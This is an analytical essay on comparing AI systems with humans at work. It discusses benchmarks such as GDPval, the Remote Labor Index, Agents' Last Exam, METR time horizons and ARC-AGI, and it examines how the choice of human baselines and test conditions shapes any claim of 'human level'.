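About half of the consultants developed a shoe for a niche market in 18 small tasks that ranged from listing ideas to writing a press release. The others advised an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

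| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of answers (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brands: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brands: coherence of the answer | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Consultants with GPT-4 did better work on the shoe tasks, finished 12.2 percent more of them and worked 25.1 percent faster. But they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right about the brands than those without it. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given both. Consultants who relied on it finished sooner and wrote more coherent recommendations, so a client would have had little reason to suspect a mistake. The trained group did worst, although with about 120 people in each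 group, the difference between it and the untrained group could be due to chance.

The experiment compares people who have AI with people who don't, so it does not measure the gap between AI and humans on a task. It also cannot show how common tasks like the brand case are, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues revised that case until GPT-4 could not solve it without guidance. But the consultants did this kind of work for a living, and many still could not tell that one task was safe to hand to GPT-4 and the other was not.

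### Three tests of paid work

Researchers have since built much larger collections of tasks from real jobs. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI and human work without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, matched or beat the human work in 47.6 percent of its comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

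Experts agreed in only 71 percent of comparisons, so part of the result is a matter of taste. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. OpenAI later reported wins or ties in 70.9 percent of comparisons for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. For newer models, people often quote GDPval-AA, a variant that rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter item, gives Opus 5 a rating of 1861, over 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of direct comparisons. Here the opponent is another AI, so the rating is not a win rate against humans.

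Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI systems on whole freelance projects instead. They bought finished work from freelancers, mostly through Upwork, along with the brief and accompanying files. The 240 projects include architecture, product design, animation, video games and data analysis, and took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. An AI system is counted as completing a project if evaluators find its version at least as good as the freelancer's and think a reasonable client would accept it.

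The best system managed 2.5 percent of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, reports 15.8 percent for Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5 in its update *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the update to July 2026 and gives 16.1 percent for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. These models also had better supporting software than their predecessors, which may account for some of the improvement.

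Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that they would agree about good work, because almost all the projects they judged were failures. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time.

Also in July 2026, 林 (2026) reported in *AI模型職場任務實測失靈 頂尖技術通過率僅24%* that the best system had passed only 24 percent of the tasks in a test from the University of California, Berkeley, and that AI remained far from human level on the difficult ones. The paper behind the report is Sun, Han and colleagues' *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). More than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks, and the researchers turned these projects into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of work done on computers. An AI agent gets a virtual computer with the necessary software and up to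 five hours.

A program scores most of the results, and a result often has to meet a basic condition before its quality counts. For example, a plan for a milling machine gets zero if the cutting tool would collide with something, however smooth the finished surface would be. GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's agent software Codex, passed 38.1 percent of the easiest group of tasks, none of the hardest, and 24.0 percent overall. GPT-5.5 in Codex solves 82 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, an earlier test of work with typed computer commands.

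Scores have risen quickly. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9 percent, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6 percent. The new version has 122 public tasks instead of 152, so these scores are not strictly comparable with those from June. Gemini's lead over Astra is four tasks.

No group of people has taken the exam under the same conditions. Every task comes from a project that an expert finished, so at least one person could do it. But another expert with the same files and five hours might fail some of the tasks. Anyone who claims that AI is far from human level on this test is therefore assuming a human baseline that nobody has measured.

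### Why the three tests disagree

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One work product | A whole freelance project | A professional workflow |
| Human time | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average | Hours to weeks |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators | Mostly programs |
| Success | Preferred to the expert's work, or as good | As good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client | Full marks |
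| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% | not listed |
| GPT-5.5 | not listed | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| Fable 5 | not listed | 15.8% | 22.0% |

GPT-5.2's result on GDPval suggests that it has overtaken professionals, while its result on the Remote Labor Index suggests that it is almost useless. Task length explains part of the difference. If a system had a 95 percent chance of getting each hour's worth of work right, and one bad hour spoiled the whole task, it would succeed on 70 percent of seven-hour tasks but only 23 percent of 29-hour projects. That 23 percent is still nine times GPT-5.2's actual success rate on the index, so length cannot be the only reason.

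The kind of work matters too. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, and they deliberately included more design, audio and video in their own benchmark. The standards of success also differ. An expert comparing two imperfect reports can prefer the AI's, whereas a client who ordered a model of a house will reject one with a missing wall, even if the rest is beautiful. In Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4 percent of the available credit but fully passed 45.9 percent of the tasks in the same runs. Which figure matters depends on whether somebody is there to finish the work.

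Even the ranking of the models differs between tests. Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but GPT-5.5 led slightly on Agents' Last Exam. The agent software around the models also differed, so the reversal may not come from the models alone.

A model can score very differently on two tests of the same kind of work. According to Snorkel AI, Opus 5.5 leads on two tests of software engineering, with 64.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 16.6 percent on SWE-bench CLI, which requires changes to several files of an existing program. People might also find the second test much harder, so the difference may not be jaggedness. Without human results on both tests, the scores show only that "software engineering" is too broad a description to predict what a model will do.

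### Time horizons

If tasks differ this much, one might still compare them by how long they take a person. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed this unit in March 2025. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. METR calculates it in five steps:

1. It collects tasks that a program can score. The original 170 came mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and took people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours.
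2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's successes and failures, with the logarithm of the human time on the horizontal axis.
5. It finds the point at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the formula

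p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a person, h the time horizon, and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50 percent. A horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7 roughly reproduce METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With these values, the model should succeed on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

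METR's scale is in minutes of human work, unlike the scale of Epoch AI's index, which uses the same kind of curve. Readers understand minutes, and a minute stays the same when a developer releases a new model. But a horizon of one hour is easy to misread. The hour is how long the work takes people, and the AI may need only a few minutes. The AI may also still do worse than people on some tasks that take them less than an hour.

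METR found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had too few tasks long enough for the model to fail regularly. This measure needs new, longer tasks whenever models improve, and someone has to spend days or weeks doing each one to find out how long it takes.

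The horizon also varies between kinds of work. In July 2025 METR applied the method to other benchmarks and found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen and mouse were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics. METR therefore presents its main estimates as horizons for software tasks. People who quote them as a measure of AI in general leave out that condition.

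Critics of the unit also point out that how long a task takes is different from how hard it is. Copying 500 addresses into a spreadsheet may take a person all day, while an expert may need only a minute to see the flaw in a proof. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, but METR found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. The human times also depend on who does the work, since someone who wrote a program will repair it much faster than a newcomer.

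The choice of 50 percent can also affect which system ranks higher. On the curve above, the horizon is 60 minutes at 50 percent reliability, 15 minutes at 80 percent and 38 seconds at 99 percent. A second system with a 50 percent horizon of 45 minutes but a steeper curve (a β of 1.4) would have an 80 percent horizon of 23 minutes. It would be ahead of the first system for someone who can't tolerate frequent failures, despite its shorter horizon at 50 percent.

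Time horizons still have some use despite these objections. In software, task length has predicted AI success well enough to reveal a steady trend over six years. But the method works only where longer tasks are harder for the AI, and training can produce systems for which longer tasks are easier.

### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzle

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (September 2026), Bhatia trained such a system from scratch on the 15 puzzle. The puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles and one gap in a four-by-four frame, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence in an artificial language with 17 symbols. The first 16 symbols of each sentence describe the starting board, the following ones name the tile that moves at each step, and a full stop marks the end.

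A conventional algorithm, the "teacher", solved a million random boards. Bhatia then trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol in the teacher's sentences. To play, the network gets a starting board and continues the sentence.

Bhatia tested the network on 3,000 random boards that were not in its training data. It made exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of them, solved two more by another route and failed on two. Memorization can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the network was trained on a million. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. It played a few moves and lost by trying to move a stuck tile. It also failed on an already solved board, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent.

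The training boards explain this. Nearly all random boards are well mixed up, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none that close. The network became very good at the boards it trained on, and its training didn't penalise it for failing on the rest.

The network had seen easy positions in training, because each of the teacher's solutions passes through several before the end. It makes a correct last move almost every time it solves a hard puzzle, but it fails when a nearly finished board comes at the start of the sequence. A person would see these as the same task, because a person looks at the tiles. The network had learned to continue a certain kind of sequence, in which nearly finished boards appear near the end.

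The network is more accurate on hard boards than on easy ones, whereas people usually learn the easy cases first and would expect anyone who can solve the hard boards to solve the easy ones too. Fitting a time horizon to the network's accuracy would therefore produce a meaningless result. Its overall success rate is equally uninformative to someone who doesn't know which boards were in the test.

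Commercial models train on far more varied material, often with rewards for correct answers as well as imitation, so the demonstration doesn't show how often they fail in this way. But their training is uneven too. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had similar strengths and weaknesses across fields. The models' average scores were roughly 55 to 85 percent in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25 percent in education. The researchers suspect this is partly because training includes many more programming-like tasks than tasks from specialised professions. In July 2026, John August found that models able to work for hours on cybersecurity flaws were still "shockingly bad" at jigsaw puzzles.

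Developers can often fix a particular failure by adding training examples. Bhatia could presumably do so by including boards that are almost solved. The main dispute between people who accept only task gaps and their critics is whether such fixes make AI more general or only add to the list of things it has practised.

### How much work counts as one task

Tasks have no natural boundaries. Sun and colleagues rejected "apply a color filter" in a video program as too narrow, but accepted moving a running cheetah into a video of another race. That involves tracking the cheetah, cutting it out frame by frame, placing it in the new scene and matching the colours, and each of these steps could count as a task. Each step could also be split into several tasks, depending on the light, the camera and the number of cheetahs. Critics conclude that a statement such as "AI beats humans on most tasks"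 has no definite meaning, because the number of tasks depends on who counts them.

The size of the gap also depends on the length of the task. If a task has ten independent steps, an AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the task about 60 percent of the time. A person who gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes it about 90 percent of the time. The gap is four percentage points per step but about thirty for the whole task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, replaces the short tasks of its first version with complete workflows for a related reason. Short tasks within a single program hardly test whether an agent can carry information from one program to another until the final product is finished.

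Defenders of task gaps can accept nearly all of this. They don't need to count tasks, since a task gap is measured on one task under stated conditions. They can also choose how large a task should be based on the purpose of the comparison. A client who orders a video pays for the finished scene, so the scene is the task. A studio that employs a person to correct the AI's mistakes cares about the separate steps.

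The conditions are hard to state, however, because a task description that is complete enough for a human colleague can leave out conditions that affect whether an AI succeeds. Bhatia's network solves 99.9 percent of random 15 puzzle boards but fails on the easiest one, so "solving the 15 puzzle" is incomplete without saying how the boards are chosen. Few people would have thought to add that before Bhatia's test. Similarly, in the consultants' brand case, "recommend a brand from the company's data" does not mention that the interviews contradict what the spreadsheet suggests.

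### From tested tasks to new ones

Even a perfect list of results covers only tasks that have already been tested. Someone who strictly believes that the gap exists only task by task could not use the list to predict anything about tomorrow's work, which always differs a little from today's. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes this point with three engineers who each design a robot for sports. One prepares the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a hidden quantity of athletic intelligence and finds none that fits all three sports. The third trains for good average performance over the whole range of sports and succeeds.

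They define this average as

E(M) = the expected value of f(t), for a task t drawn at random from Q

where f(t) is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q says how likely each task is to come up. The definition makes no claim about what goes on inside the model. It needs no fixed list either, because the tasks in a test are only a sample from Q.

This is also the best reply to the objection that results on a finite list of tasks are no evidence about new ones. Polling companies question a thousand voters to draw conclusions about millions, and testers can sample tasks in the same way. Gemini 4 Carbon's 45.9 percent on 122 tasks would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 37 to 55 percent for new tasks of the same kind. Dhar and colleagues similarly derive a margin of error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Sun and colleagues keep about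 nine-tenths of their tasks secret and rotate them, so they can check whether a system has improved at this kind of work or has only learned the published examples.

The reply holds only if the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. Bhatia's random boards were representative of other random boards, but Bhatia could learn nothing about easy boards from them. Real collections are not random samples of work, because their makers leave out whatever they can't score. Q is also effectively a set of weights on tasks, so someone has to choose it.

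Dhar and colleagues recommend plotting success against difficulty, because two systems can have the same average although one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. Their proposed measure of generality is less convincing. It is 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes over the difficulty scale, and the spread doesn't change if all the successes move up the scale together. A system that solves only tasks of difficulty 30 to 40 therefore gets the same generality score as one that solves only tasks of difficulty 0 to 10. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 scores eleven times as high as one that solves everything up to 10.

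In practice everyone assumes that certain tasks go together. Dawn Song, one of the researchers behind Agents' Last Exam, told reporters that AI would probably affect routine jobs with well-defined procedures first, and jobs that require many decisions later. According to 林, Song said the key factor was the nature of the work, not the industry. Nobody has tested this forecast, and it assumes that whether a job is "routine" and "well-defined" affects how well an AI can do it. That is a much weaker claim than that there is one general gap, and tests can refute it, but it goes beyond a list of gaps on individual tasks.

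### Skill and the ability to acquire skill

The AI researcher François Chollet raised a deeper objection in the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and the amount of experience it has had. Developers can produce almost any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in rules, so a high score on a known task is little evidence of how a system will handle an unknown one.

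Bhatia's network plays the 15 puzzle better than most people on random boards, but people are far ahead in how little practice they need and how much of it carries over to easy boards. The network needed a million solved examples, whereas a person can start with an explanation of the rules and a few attempts.

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure something closer to intelligence in this sense. Each of its grid puzzles comes with a few worked examples and follows its own rule, so practice on other puzzles should help only a little. The solver needs only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Most language models did badly until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the cost limit and 87.5 percent with much more computing power.

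The organisation behind the test has twice replaced it with a harder one. On ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, leading models first scored in the single digits, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 percent in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When it was released, people had solved every game, while the leading models scored below 1 percent.

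Critics of task gaps can point out that scores drop with each new version of ARC-AGI. If models had solved the earlier puzzles through a general ability to learn, more of that success should have carried over to puzzles that people find only somewhat harder. Defenders can reply that models went from almost nothing to a high score on ARC-AGI-2 in less than a year. Developers may have trained for each format once it became famous, or models may have made real gains in reasoning that show only above a certain level. Either explanation fits both the drops and the fast recovery, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

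The forum essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* applies Chollet's point to everyday failures. It describes models from early 2025 failing at a sliding puzzle and other simple problems. The author was certain that models would manage all of them after training on such problems, but worried that so much other training had not already been enough. These examples are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the argument can always be tried again with a task that nobody has trained models for.

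A defender of task gaps can reasonably reply to Chollet that, in practice, an employer who needs translations cares whether they are accurate, not how many books the translator learned from. Learning ability matters when the work changes, and then one can test it like any other task, by giving a system unfamiliar work and measuring how quickly it improves. Dhar and colleagues add that models with higher ARC-AGI scores do not always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the more helpful of two answers. A test of learning ability is therefore still a test on particular tasks, and someone has to show that it predicts performance on other tasks.

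### From tasks to jobs

A system that can do every task in a job description may still be unable to do the job. Employees also decide what to do next, ask for missing information and remember what a client disliked last time. The tests of paid work largely leave out these parts of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the AI all the context in a single request and excluded tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. The models did worse when they were given less context. Mazeika and colleagues removed projects that required contact with the client. In Mollick's trial, too, Fable 5.2 had less trouble with any single piece of work than with noticing when to stop.

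Some newer tests try to include the connections between tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of related professional assignments in which a system can use what it learned from earlier ones. But the work itself is also changing, so a list of tasks based on last year's jobs may be out of date by next year. *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelance work that OpenAI did with Upwork and published in November 2026, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways in projects that involve AI.

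People who defend comparing AI and humans task by task can treat a whole job as one long task. An example is "Run this shop's customer service for three months, with no more complaints than last year," which states the conditions and the standard of success. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a company can run only a few, but they don't require a theory of how smaller tasks add up to a job.

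They can also reply that AI does not have to do a whole job to be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who lets the AI try a task first, checks the result, and does the task personally if the result is not good enough. Suppose the task takes seven hours, checking takes one, and the AI's work is satisfactory 47.6 percent of the time. The expert then needs 1 + 0.524 × 7 hours on average, or about 4.7. The arrangement saves time if the AI succeeds on more than one task in seven, well below the level at which it would match the expert. The calculation assumes that the expert notices every failure, but many of the consultants with the brand case did not notice when the AI was wrong.

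## Which humans, and under what conditions

To measure the gap on even one task, evaluators have to choose whether to compare the AI with ordinary members of the public, people who do the work for a living, the best available expert, or a team. They also have to decide how much time these people get, which tools they may use, how often they may try, and what they are paid if they succeed. The same AI score can be above or below "human level" depending on these choices.

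### One agent and three human baselines

ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, comes with unusually detailed human results. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game they played. The foundation published 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that an AI agent called SARBLOH cleared 143 of these levels in one run. Whether that counts as human level depends on the row of this table:

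| Human result | Levels cleared | Agent, with 143 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Average player | 116 to 132 | Above |
| Median player in each game | 134 to 141 | About level |
| Best player in each game | 183 | Below |

The first two human results are ranges calculated from ARC Prize's data, which list only the ten best scores for each game. The average is lower than the median because some players never got past the first levels. The last row uses the best player's score in each game, so it describes a team more than a person.

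The official score adds a fourth comparison, between the number of actions a player needs to clear each level and the number the median player needs. Matching the median on every level would score 100 percent. SARBLOH scored 59.4 percent, but it was at least as efficient as the human baseline on 66 percent of the levels it cleared.

The conditions also differed somewhat. SARBLOH planned its moves by writing search programs in Python, while people had to plan in their heads. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. SARBLOH's run took 8.2 hours and a human session lasted 90 minutes, though nobody had to play all 25 games in that time. Because these games are public, developers can study them in advance, which the human participants could not do.

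### What "100 percent" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-3. Yet people beat the game in only 145 of the 342 published attempts, or 42 percent, and in 15 of the 25 games, most players failed. Both figures are correct because ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people had beaten it, and otherwise revised it or left it out. Humans can solve 100 percent of any test built this way.

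The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* found the same problem in the previous version. The leaderboard listed humans at 100 percent because at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each task had solved it, or part of it. The average participant solved about 53 percent or fewer of the tasks used to score AI models. GPT-5.2, with 52.9 percent, was therefore level with the average participant but 47 points below the leaderboard's human score. Gemini 3 Deep Think, with 84.6 percent, was far above the average participant but still below the leaderboard's human score. Johnivan (2025), in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, gave a third figure, a human average of 60 percent.

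The 98 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard was the score of one person who attempted all the tasks. An independent study of 1,729 online workers found an average of 64 percent on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Someone who compared the leaderboards for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 would conclude that ARC-AGI-2 was slightly easier for people, although its makers designed it to be harder.

The rule of two solvers also lets in some tasks that hardly anyone can do. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is still a 26 percent chance that at least two out of nine testers will. According to the post, more than 300 candidate tasks had fewer than two solvers, so some of the accepted tasks probably got in this way.

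Comparing one AI with a group of people can be misleading even when nobody picks out the best result. ForecastBench tests how well language models predict real events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* compared them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. A reader objected that it compared a single model's forecast with the median of many people's forecasts. A median removes much of the error that individuals make in opposite directions, so it usually beats most of the people in the group. A model could therefore do worse than the median but better than nearly every individual in the group.

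Human baselines can also be too low. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a study that compared doctors' replies to 195 medical questions on Reddit with ChatGPT's. The raters judged 78 percent of ChatGPT's replies to be good or very good, but only 22 percent of the doctors'. The doctors were answering strangers on a forum, so the result is weak evidence of how they treat patients whom they can examine and question.

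### Time, attempts and pay

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much the conditions alone can change a human score. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and gave them to people under four conditions. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, usually too short to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked. They saw the question either only after the image or beforehand as well. These are the shares of correct answers:

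| | Question only after the image | Question also before the image |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of the 20 AI models that took the same test, 13 beat the people who got only a glimpse and weren't told the question beforehand. Only six beat the people who knew the question and could take their time. Whether the other seven of those 13 count as "superhuman" depends on the viewing conditions.

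Even 81 percent is not the best people can do. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, Kang and colleagues' participants never averaged more than 60.6 percent, whereas the published human score is 98.95 percent. The two tests used different formats and numbers of questions, but Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see on a screen of fixed size. They recommend letting people zoom in on such images, or stating that the display limited the score.

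The number of attempts similarly affects scores. ARC-AGI-2 allows two answers per task. A person with an independent 50 percent chance of success on each attempt will solve 75 percent of the tasks with two attempts, with no change in ability.

Pay affects how people use their time. ARC-AGI-2's participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, plus a fee for turning up. The best way to earn money was to give up quickly on hard tasks and look for easier ones, as noted in the forum post on the human baseline. Their 53 percent score may underestimate how well they could have done with a fixed set of tasks and more patience.

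The cost of human work also depends on what is counted. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task. Humans cost $5 per task if one counts only the payment for a solution, but Johnivan reports $17 per task for the human panel. The AI is cheaper by a factor of about three on the first figure and nine on the second.

### Missing human baselines

Readers often can't tell which of these choices a benchmark's makers made. Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers that introduce tests in which models answer questions about images. For each paper, they recorded whether it included a human baseline, how many people took part, and details such as time limits, question order, screen size and image resolution.

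Fifty-two of the papers had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen's resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful but poorly documented. Still, a reader who doesn't know the conditions can't tell whether a model that scores 75 percent is better or worse than people. The audit covers one kind of benchmark, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

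Better reporting would not take much work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the AI's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical, and to offer another point of reference.

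### Two definitions of human level

The choice of humans matters even more in claims about AI as a whole. Helen Toner notes that definitions of artificial general intelligence differ on whether AI must match humans or exceed them, whether all tasks count or only cognitive ones, and whether AI must be able to do most of those tasks or all of them. Two definitions in use in 2026 differ widely on these questions.

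Under Mollick's definition, by which Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, a system must match most human experts at most intellectual computer tasks. The milestone in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is much stricter. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

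Suppose a system outperformed 60 percent of experts on 70 percent of computer tasks in every occupation. It would meet Mollick's definition but fall far short of both of the institute's percentages. If it improved to the 95th percentile on 95 percent of tasks in every occupation except psychotherapy, it would still miss the institute's milestone. Mollick's definition excludes most of psychotherapy because it leaves out dealing with other people.

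The institute fixes the human standard at its 2025 level, so the bar does not rise if lawyers get better at their work by using AI. Its cost limit is harder to apply, because the two human prices for an ARC-AGI-2 task put the limit at either $25 or $85. A footnote in the institute's post also describes the milestone differently, as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

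In April and May 2026, the institute asked experts when most members of its panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. This is consistent with Mollick's "almost" in November 2026, because a system can be close to his standard and decades away from the survey's. The experts may also have been too cautious. Their median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

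### Performance and competence

Even with the right group of people, a test can measure something other than the intended ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and psychology to this problem. *Competence* is the knowledge or ability inside a system, close to what "capability" has meant so far. *Performance* is what the system does when a test asks it to show that ability. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error, because they know the right form.

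Psychologists who study minds unlike their own have long had to separate a lack of ability from an obstacle to showing it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they expected the floating object to fall. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but they may have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, so in this case the difference from humans was real.

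Firestone calls such tests *species-fair* and wants the same standard for machines. One method is to give machines human limitations. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make an image-recognition network call it a dog, although people see no difference. But the network receives every pixel, while people see it on a screen and through imperfect eyes. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to fool them became visible and dog-like, and people who saw the altered picture briefly made the same mistake.

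People can also be tested under the same limitations as machines. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", but they can only choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same list agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

In other cases a fair comparison needs different materials for each side. People seemed to recognise cropped pictures in an all-or-nothing way, with accuracy collapsing below a certain size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops for people. When crops were chosen for the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

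Firestone expects some differences to remain. In one study, nine networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a trivial task for people. Firestone took this as a real difference in ability because poor eyesight, a restricted list of answers and badly matched materials could not explain it. The result concerns image networks of that period, but the same method of removing superficial obstacles and seeing how much of the gap remains can be applied to any system.

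### Nested sentences with and without practice

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a gap between people and language models that disappeared. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had studied sentences with nested clauses, such as "The boys that the dog that the cats fear chases run." To choose between "run" and "runs", a reader has to remember that the subject is "boys", despite "dog" and "cats" in between. People did better than language models on the difficult sentences, which seemed to show that the models had not mastered this part of grammar.

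Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had to continue the sentences without any explanation of the task. Lampinen put a few examples before each test sentence to match the practice people had been given. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any that people had been tested on.

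The human and model scores in the original comparison were both accurate. It was a mistake to attribute the whole difference between them to grammar, because some of it came from knowing what the task was.

### Human-centred bias

Researchers have good reason to be suspicious when a model passes a test, since it may have memorised the answers. Millière and Rathkopf argue that they should be more suspicious of failures too. They use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when something incidental may have caused the failure. The missing instructions in the nested-sentence study are one such incidental cause. Another is limited computation. Some models fail a problem when they have to answer immediately but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps.

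The form of the question can be an obstacle too. A researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or check which one it assigns the higher probability. The second method often gives better results, especially for small models. A model may have learned which sentence is grammatical without having learned to answer questions about grammar.

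Researchers can disagree about which demands of a task are incidental to the ability it tests. Language models can solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but they did worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original success, replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool. Their defense depends on whether counting is part of analogical reasoning. Under Millière and Rathkopf's test, a demand is incidental only if it lowers the results and is separate from the ability itself. This prevents people from explaining away every failure, but they still have to agree on what the ability includes.

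A second bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a model's success because the model doesn't work the way humans do. A model that has memorised a list of sums can't add, but one that has learned a general method can, even if no human uses that method. One might object that humans are the only possible standard because they are the only certain example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but they don't want researchers to define every ability by how humans happen to carry it out.

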